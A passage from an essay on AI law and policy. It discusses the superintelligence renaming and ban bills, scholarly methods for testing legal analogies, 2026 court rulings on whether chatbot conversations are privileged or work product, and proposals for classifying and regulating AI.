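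The Accord had no deadlines until 3 December. *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (Reuters, 2026) reported that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for their internal controls are due by 31 January 2027, so the companies will choose their auditors before the standards are settled. An auditor whom a company chooses and pays also has a reason to be lenient.

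Still, these companies have more to do under the Accord than under the renaming order. The Accord might also have some legal force, because the FTC has long treated a company's broken public promises as deceptive. A company that announced an independent audit and then skipped it would risk FTC action, provided the agency was willing to act against a partner of the White House.

### A bill to ban superintelligence

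Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar also used the word "superintelligence" in September 2026, but for something much narrower. Their Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Congress has not passed, would outlaw superintelligent AI and systems with certain "precursor" traits, pause advanced AI development and create a federal department for AI. The bill uses the word for a level of ability that nobody should reach, while the order applies it to everything from a loan-scoring program upwards. The bill puts safety and human control first and assumes a large gap in existing law, whereas the order emphasises promise and national achievement and assumes no gap.

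Reason, a libertarian magazine, objects in *Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI* (2026) that the listed traits would cover systems people already use. Any such ban has to identify earlier systems by their traits, because a ban that applied only to finished superintelligence would come too late to prevent it. But traits that appear early enough to serve as a warning may already be present in useful products. The sponsors could answer that a pause is meant to stop some of those products, but they would then have to defend the pause on its merits, because most people who hear "ban superintelligence" will not think of software they already use.

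In November Casar prioritized a narrower ban on recursive self-improvement, meaning AI that builds better AI. The ban targets an activity that inspectors could look for, and it has some support in the industry. According to Giella, Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, wrote that it is hard to imagine humanity keeping control over "fully unconstrained recursive self-improvement". Legislators would still have to specify how much help human researchers may accept from AI.

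The new federal name makes the sponsors' case harder to explain. Politico, quoted by Political Wire, described the renaming as an effort to rebrand the technology "amid calls to rein in its development". If every AI system is called Super Intelligence, a ban on superintelligence sounds as if it would cover even spam filters, and Trump can say he is "100% in favor of Super Intelligence" without specifying whether he wants machines that surpass people. Nobody has shown that he chose the name for this purpose, and he had disliked the word "artificial" since at least 2025. Representative Ted Lieu of California expects Congress to keep distinguishing superintelligence from other AI and to use the term only for frontier models that are near or past that level.

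The confusion is unlikely to affect the bill itself, because a court would apply the bill's own definitions. It is more likely to affect documents that leave the word undefined, since judges usually give such words their ordinary meaning. Suppose an insurance policy excludes losses caused by "superintelligence", and a shop's billing chatbot overcharges its customers. Before September 2026 the insurer could hardly have relied on the exclusion, but now it could cite thousands of federal documents that use almost the same word for chatbots. The shop would probably win, because American courts tend to read unclear policies against the insurer, but it might have to go to court.

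## Ways to test a comparison before it becomes law

Trump took the unusual step of polling his followers on X to look for an official name for AI, but many comparisons have entered AI law with no more checking. Lawyers propose them to win cases, companies propose them to escape rules, and judges or legislators adopt them. Scholars have suggested more deliberate procedures.

### Three procedures

Crootof and Ard treat the choice of an analogy as one step in a longer sequence. An official first works out what is uncertain: whether a rule applies to the technology, whether the rule still serves its purpose, or which institution should decide. She then decides whether to wait for specific harms or act in advance, and after that whether to extend an old rule, write a new one or rethink the whole body of law.

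Each of those responses relies on analogies. To choose an analogy, the official identifies the purpose of the rule and the traits of the technology that matter to that purpose. She considers several possible comparisons, explains her choice and admits where it fails. She should also disclose how she framed the question, since the phrasing can favour old law or new, as with the houseboat. She should review her choice as the technology and its uses change.

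Crootof and Ard warn that an analogy that "accomplishes an immediate aim" may hide differences that matter later. Their example is the London Naval Treaty of 1930, which applied the rules for surface warships to submarines. A submarine crew had to bring the people on a merchant ship to safety before sinking it. Submarines had no room for them and could not safely escort the ship to port, so navies widely ignored the rule in the Second World War. The rule still binds the states that joined the treaty.

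The best comparison can also depend on the legal question. When armies ask how they may lawfully use an autonomous weapon, they can compare it with other weapons. When a court asks who should answer for the weapon's mistakes, Crootof and Ard prefer to compare it with a child soldier or an animal in combat, because it acts independently and the threat of punishment does not deter it. International criminal law does not hold children or animals liable, so this comparison shows a gap in liability.

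In the Institute for Law & AI's survey, Maas names three risks of careless analogies. Choosing one analogy hides the fact that others were possible. An analogy can miss an important trait of the technology or suggest one that does not exist. It can also keep people from understanding the technology on its own terms. The saying that data is the new oil, for instance, implies that data belongs to whoever extracts it and leaves out the people it came from.

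Maas suggests asking which metaphors a discussion relies on, which others could describe the same features, what each emphasizes and hides, and what it implies for regulation. The last question covers the allies a metaphor attracts and the institutions it would put in charge.

A third procedure is for analysing speeches and policy papers. Stone (2026) complains in *Narrative Frames* that researchers often invent a new list of metaphors for each study, which makes their results hard to compare. Stone sorted 685 metaphors from the MetaNet database into themes, checked them against 82 earlier studies and arrived at 49 standard frames. Studies of political metaphor usually identify the metaphors, interpret what they support or undermine, and then explain who uses them and why. The standard frames are meant to make the first two stages less subjective. A fixed list also helps researchers notice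 which frames are missing from a debate.

Stone's scheme inherits some problems from the older list behind MetaNet, which critics accuse of favouring Western, English-speaking cultures. It is also less useful to a judge, because a general frame does not come with legal rules. Crootof and Ard's procedure leads to rules, but a review in Jotwell points out that its success depends on empirical claims about legal reasoning that their article does not test.

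### The nurse's conversation

Suppose the nurse who was refused a car loan decides to sue the bank. She tells a chatbot how badly she has slept since the refusal, pastes in an email from her lawyer and asks for her best arguments. The bank then demands the transcript. The table applies Maas's questions to three comparisons, under American law.

| The chat is like | Brings forward | Leaves out | Protection against the bank's demand |
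|---|---|---|---|
| Talking to a lawyer or doctor | Candour, since people who fear exposure hold back facts | Professionals have duties to the client and a licence to lose | Strong, because the nurse can usually refuse |
| Writing in a notebook | Freedom to think on paper | A notebook does not answer, and no company holds a copy | Partial, because the law shields notes for a lawsuit but not an ordinary diary |
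| Using a website that keeps records | The company's copy and the court's need for evidence | People tell chatbots things they would never tell a shop | Weak, because the bank can demand whatever is relevant |

Privilege, the strong protection, is a right to keep a conversation out of evidence. Work product protects lawsuit notes, but a court can override it for good reason. Police with a warrant can seize a diary. The Supreme Court decided in the 1970s that people generally cannot expect privacy in information they have given a bank or telephone company, though in 2018 it made an exception for a phone's location history.

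Courts already use transcripts of AI chats. *Your AI chats could be used in court* (Bradbury, 2026) reports that The Washington Post found chat histories in 12 legal cases.

### What American judges decided in 2026

Bradley Heppner, an executive accused of defrauding investors of more than $150 million, used Anthropic's chatbot Claude to write reports on his possible defence after learning that he was the target of a criminal investigation. He did this on his own initiative and later shared the reports with his lawyers. FBI agents seized about 31 of these documents. In *United States v. Heppner* (2026), Judge Jed Rakoff of the federal court for the Southern District of New York ruled that prosecutors could read them.

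Rakoff reasoned that Claude is not a lawyer, and that a discussion between two non-lawyers is not privileged. Some commentators had compared Claude with an online word processor, but he answered that using a word processor does not create a privilege either. Quoting Ira Robbins's essay *Against an AI Privilege*, he reasoned that every recognised privilege requires "a trusting human relationship". He also rejected the comparison with confidential notes for a lawyer, because Heppner had first shared the equivalent of his notes with a third party. Anthropic's privacy policy allowed the company to train on conversations and to disclose them to others, including government regulators. Rakoff added that if Heppner's lawyers had told him to use Claude, it might have counted as something like a trained professional working for them.

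Rakoff had announced this result from the bench on 10 February. The same day, Anthony Patti, a federal magistrate judge in Michigan, reached the opposite result in *Warner v. Gilbarco, Inc* (2026). Sohyon Warner was representing herself in a suit against a company, which asked for everything about her use of AI in the case. Patti refused, holding that her material was work product. A person loses that protection by disclosing the material to an opponent, or in a way likely to reach one, and Patti wrote that ChatGPT and similar programs "are tools, not persons".

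Other judges followed Patti's approach. In March, a federal magistrate judge in Colorado let a man without a lawyer claim work-product protection for his use of AI. He still had to name any tool he had used with confidential information from the case, according to eDiscovery Today's *Use of AI Does Not Eliminate All Expectations of Privacy, Says Court* (2026). In June, Judge Grant Dorfman of the Texas Business Court privately read an executive's ChatGPT conversations and protected most of them. Lee, Ryan and colleagues (2026) report in *When Your Litigation Team Uses ChatGPT* that a New York court also departed from *Heppner* within days.

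The wording of the rules explains part of the split. Haynes Boone's *Work Product Protection Can Extend to a Litigant’s AI Conversations* notes that the Texas rule covers material prepared "by or for a party", whether or not a lawyer asked for it. But the federal rule Patti applied also covers what a party prepares. He and Rakoff disagreed about the purpose of work product protection. Rakoff thought it protects lawyers' thinking, so it mattered that Heppner had acted alone. Patti thought it protects the thinking of both sides, so he considered whether an opponent was likely to see the material. As with the Montana liquor statute, the judge's view of the rule's purpose determined which traits counted.

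Under Rakoff's reasoning, the nurse would have to hand over the transcript, and she might also lose privilege over the email she pasted into the chat. Patti's reasoning would protect the nurse's request for arguments, but perhaps not her account of her sleep if she was only looking for comfort. The contrary rulings concern work product, and none of them treats a chatbot as a lawyer.

Critics of *Heppner* suggest another comparison, with a translator. Curl and Kshirsagar (2026), in *AI and Privilege After United States v. Heppner*, ask whether a defendant who used an AI translator would also lose the privilege, and argue that the ruling threatens the access to legal services that AI can provide. American courts have long let clients use a human interpreter to talk to a lawyer without losing the privilege. The comparison fits a client who uses a chatbot to put a message to her lawyer into clear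 English, but it fits Heppner less well because he asked for new ideas about his defence. A defence of the ruling from the NDNY Federal Court Bar Association calls the chatbot an interlocutor, which describes Heppner's use better.

Rakoff's argument about the privacy policy is his weakest. Email providers also reserve the right to disclose messages in some circumstances, yet clients do not lose the privilege by emailing their lawyers. According to the Washington Legal Foundation (2026), he left open whether the result would change with a different privacy policy, a tool closed to the public, or use at a lawyer's direction. If those details decide whether the privilege applies, people who can afford a lawyer and a business account will get more privacy than people who turn to a free chatbot because they can afford neither.

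### Altman's "AI privilege"

In June 2025 Sam Altman called for an "AI privilege" and wrote that talking to an AI should be like talking to a lawyer or a doctor. OpenAI was then fighting a court order that required it to keep chats it would otherwise have deleted. The order came in copyright suits brought by news publishers and authors. A later ruling in that litigation made 20 million ChatGPT conversations likely subject to compelled production, according to the National Law Review's *Your AI Conversations Are Not Privileged* (2026).

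Crootof and Ard's warning about immediate aims applies here. A privilege would protect users, but it could also keep evidence from people who sue OpenAI. The widow who says ChatGPT helped the Florida State University gunman would need his conversations, and he could refuse to release them unless the privilege had an exception for planning crimes, as attorney-client privilege does.

Privilege also protects users less than they may think. It keeps a conversation out of court but does not stop the company from reading it or training on it. A separate duty of confidentiality restricts what lawyers and doctors do with what they hear, and regulators can discipline them for breaking it. Someone who takes Altman's comparison seriously should want OpenAI to accept that duty too, and perhaps the licensing that Illinois requires of therapists.

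A legislature could instead answer each legal question separately. It could protect whatever a person writes to prepare her own case, with or without a chatbot, limit what companies do with chatbot conversations, and then decide when police may read them. The notebook is a good comparison for the first rule, and the doctor for the second.

### Whether definitions can replace metaphors

Drafters might try to avoid comparisons by defining AI by its technical features. Maas cites research by Krafft and colleagues, who found that AI researchers tend to define AI this way, while policymakers more often define it by human-like performance. Definitions based on human-like performance might draw policymakers' attention to future threats and away from the software that agencies already use. Reed (2025), in *Human like or a tool?*, proposes to compare "human-like" and "tool" language in the EU's AI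 Act and a 2020 American statute, but the abstract reports no results yet.

A precise definition can also fail because the technology changes. In the 1990s the United States restricted exports of "high-performance computers" using thresholds that assumed computing power would change far less than it did. The Outer Space Treaty prohibits putting nuclear weapons in orbit, but the Soviet Union later developed a system that could send them through space without technically putting them in orbit.

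Definitions have an advantage over metaphors because lawyers can point to the words that cause a problem and legislators can amend them. Definitions work best after someone has examined the comparison behind them. A statute that defined a chatbot conversation as "data a user supplies to a service" would sound neutral, but it would rely on a comparison between chatbots and websites.

### A category of its own

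*The Digital Gorilla* (Parra-Orlandoni, Schnyder and Mallet, 2026) argues that the comparisons themselves are the problem. It describes an "analogy trap", in which officials treat AI as a product, a platform or infrastructure because they already have laws for those things. The paper argues that the EU's AI Act does all three in different places, and that the result is a patchwork with no shared account of who is responsible. It proposes treating certain advanced AI systems as a fourth actor in society, alongside people, the state and enterprises, then tracing how economic, epistemic, narrative, authoritative and physical power moves among the four and designing checks and balances like those in a constitution.

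Parra-Orlandoni and her co-authors call this claim "functional, not ontological" because it describes what AI systems do and does not make them persons. The proposal still relies on metaphors. Its title refers to a gorilla in the room that nobody mentions, the word "actor" likens software to a government or a company, and the checks and balances come from constitutional law. The co-authors accept that reasoning by analogy is a normal way for institutions to learn.

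Treating a chatbot as an actor raises the question of how much power comes from holding the confidences of hundreds of millions of people, which the other comparisons miss. It is less helpful to a judge ruling on one transcript, and it could even harm the user. Warner kept her material private because Patti considered ChatGPT a tool. If he had considered it an actor, the opposing company could have argued that she had shared the material with someone else.

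A patchwork of legal categories is not always a mistake. Crootof and Ard suggest that a self-driving truck might reasonably count as a vehicle under speed limits and as a servant when a court decides who pays for an accident. The proposal is more useful for finding concentrations of power that existing laws don't cover than for replacing those laws.

### Words that are useful because they are vague

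The procedures assume that people want accurate words, but some have reasons to prefer ambiguous ones. Linguists call a word with several related meanings "polysemous". *Strategic Polysemy in AI Discourse* (LaCroix, Mallory and Luccioni, 2026) argues that AI researchers and companies use familiar words in narrow technical senses, so that the public hears the familiar meaning while the speaker can retreat to the technical one when challenged. The paper calls this "glosslighting".

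One of their examples is "Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models", the paper that popularised getting a model to write intermediate steps before its answer. Despite its title, the paper left open whether the model was "actually 'reasoning'". Similarly, "alignment" suggests harmony with human values, but developers typically measure it by narrower proxies, such as how well a model learns people's stated preferences.

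LaCroix and colleagues use "strategic" to mean that the effects are foreseeable and that institutions reward them, not that speakers intend to deceive. This makes their charge easier to support but also milder, since a researcher could use a word sincerely and still fit the description. Another of their examples, "hallucination", is unflattering to a company whose product invents court cases.

These procedures have a limit, because nobody can make a company examine a word that serves it well, but its opponents and regulators can examine the word themselves. When a company tells a legislative committee that its model is aligned, a member can ask which test the model passed and propose putting that test in the bill instead of the word "aligned".

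### Separate rules for predicting and generating

A comparison has less to cover if the law distinguishes between kinds of AI. *Distinguishing Predictive and Generative AI in Regulation* (Wang, Barocas and colleagues, 2025) separates predictive systems, which developers train for a particular task such as estimating who will repay a loan, from generative ones, which have no single task. Predictive systems mostly help to make decisions about people, so they raise similar concerns about fairness and explanation in lending, hiring and housing. One comparison, perhaps with an official who must give reasons, can cover many of these systems.

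Generative systems lack this common purpose. The same model can write a children's story, a contract or a computer program, and the dangers range from unsuitable content to security flaws. Wang and colleagues list three more differences. Evaluators cannot test a generative model against one known right answer, as they can with a loan prediction. Generative AI also raises new legal concerns, which bring in different experts and interested parties. Finally, responsibility is spread across the companies that build, adapt and deploy the model.

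They recommend regulating uses and their effects, relying sparingly on technical measures such as computing power, and looking for safeguards at every point in the chain. These recommendations matter more than the division, because a bank can also use a generative model to judge loan applications. Under a law based on the technology, the nurse's right to an explanation might depend on which kind of software the bank had bought, whereas a law based on the use would give her the same right either way.
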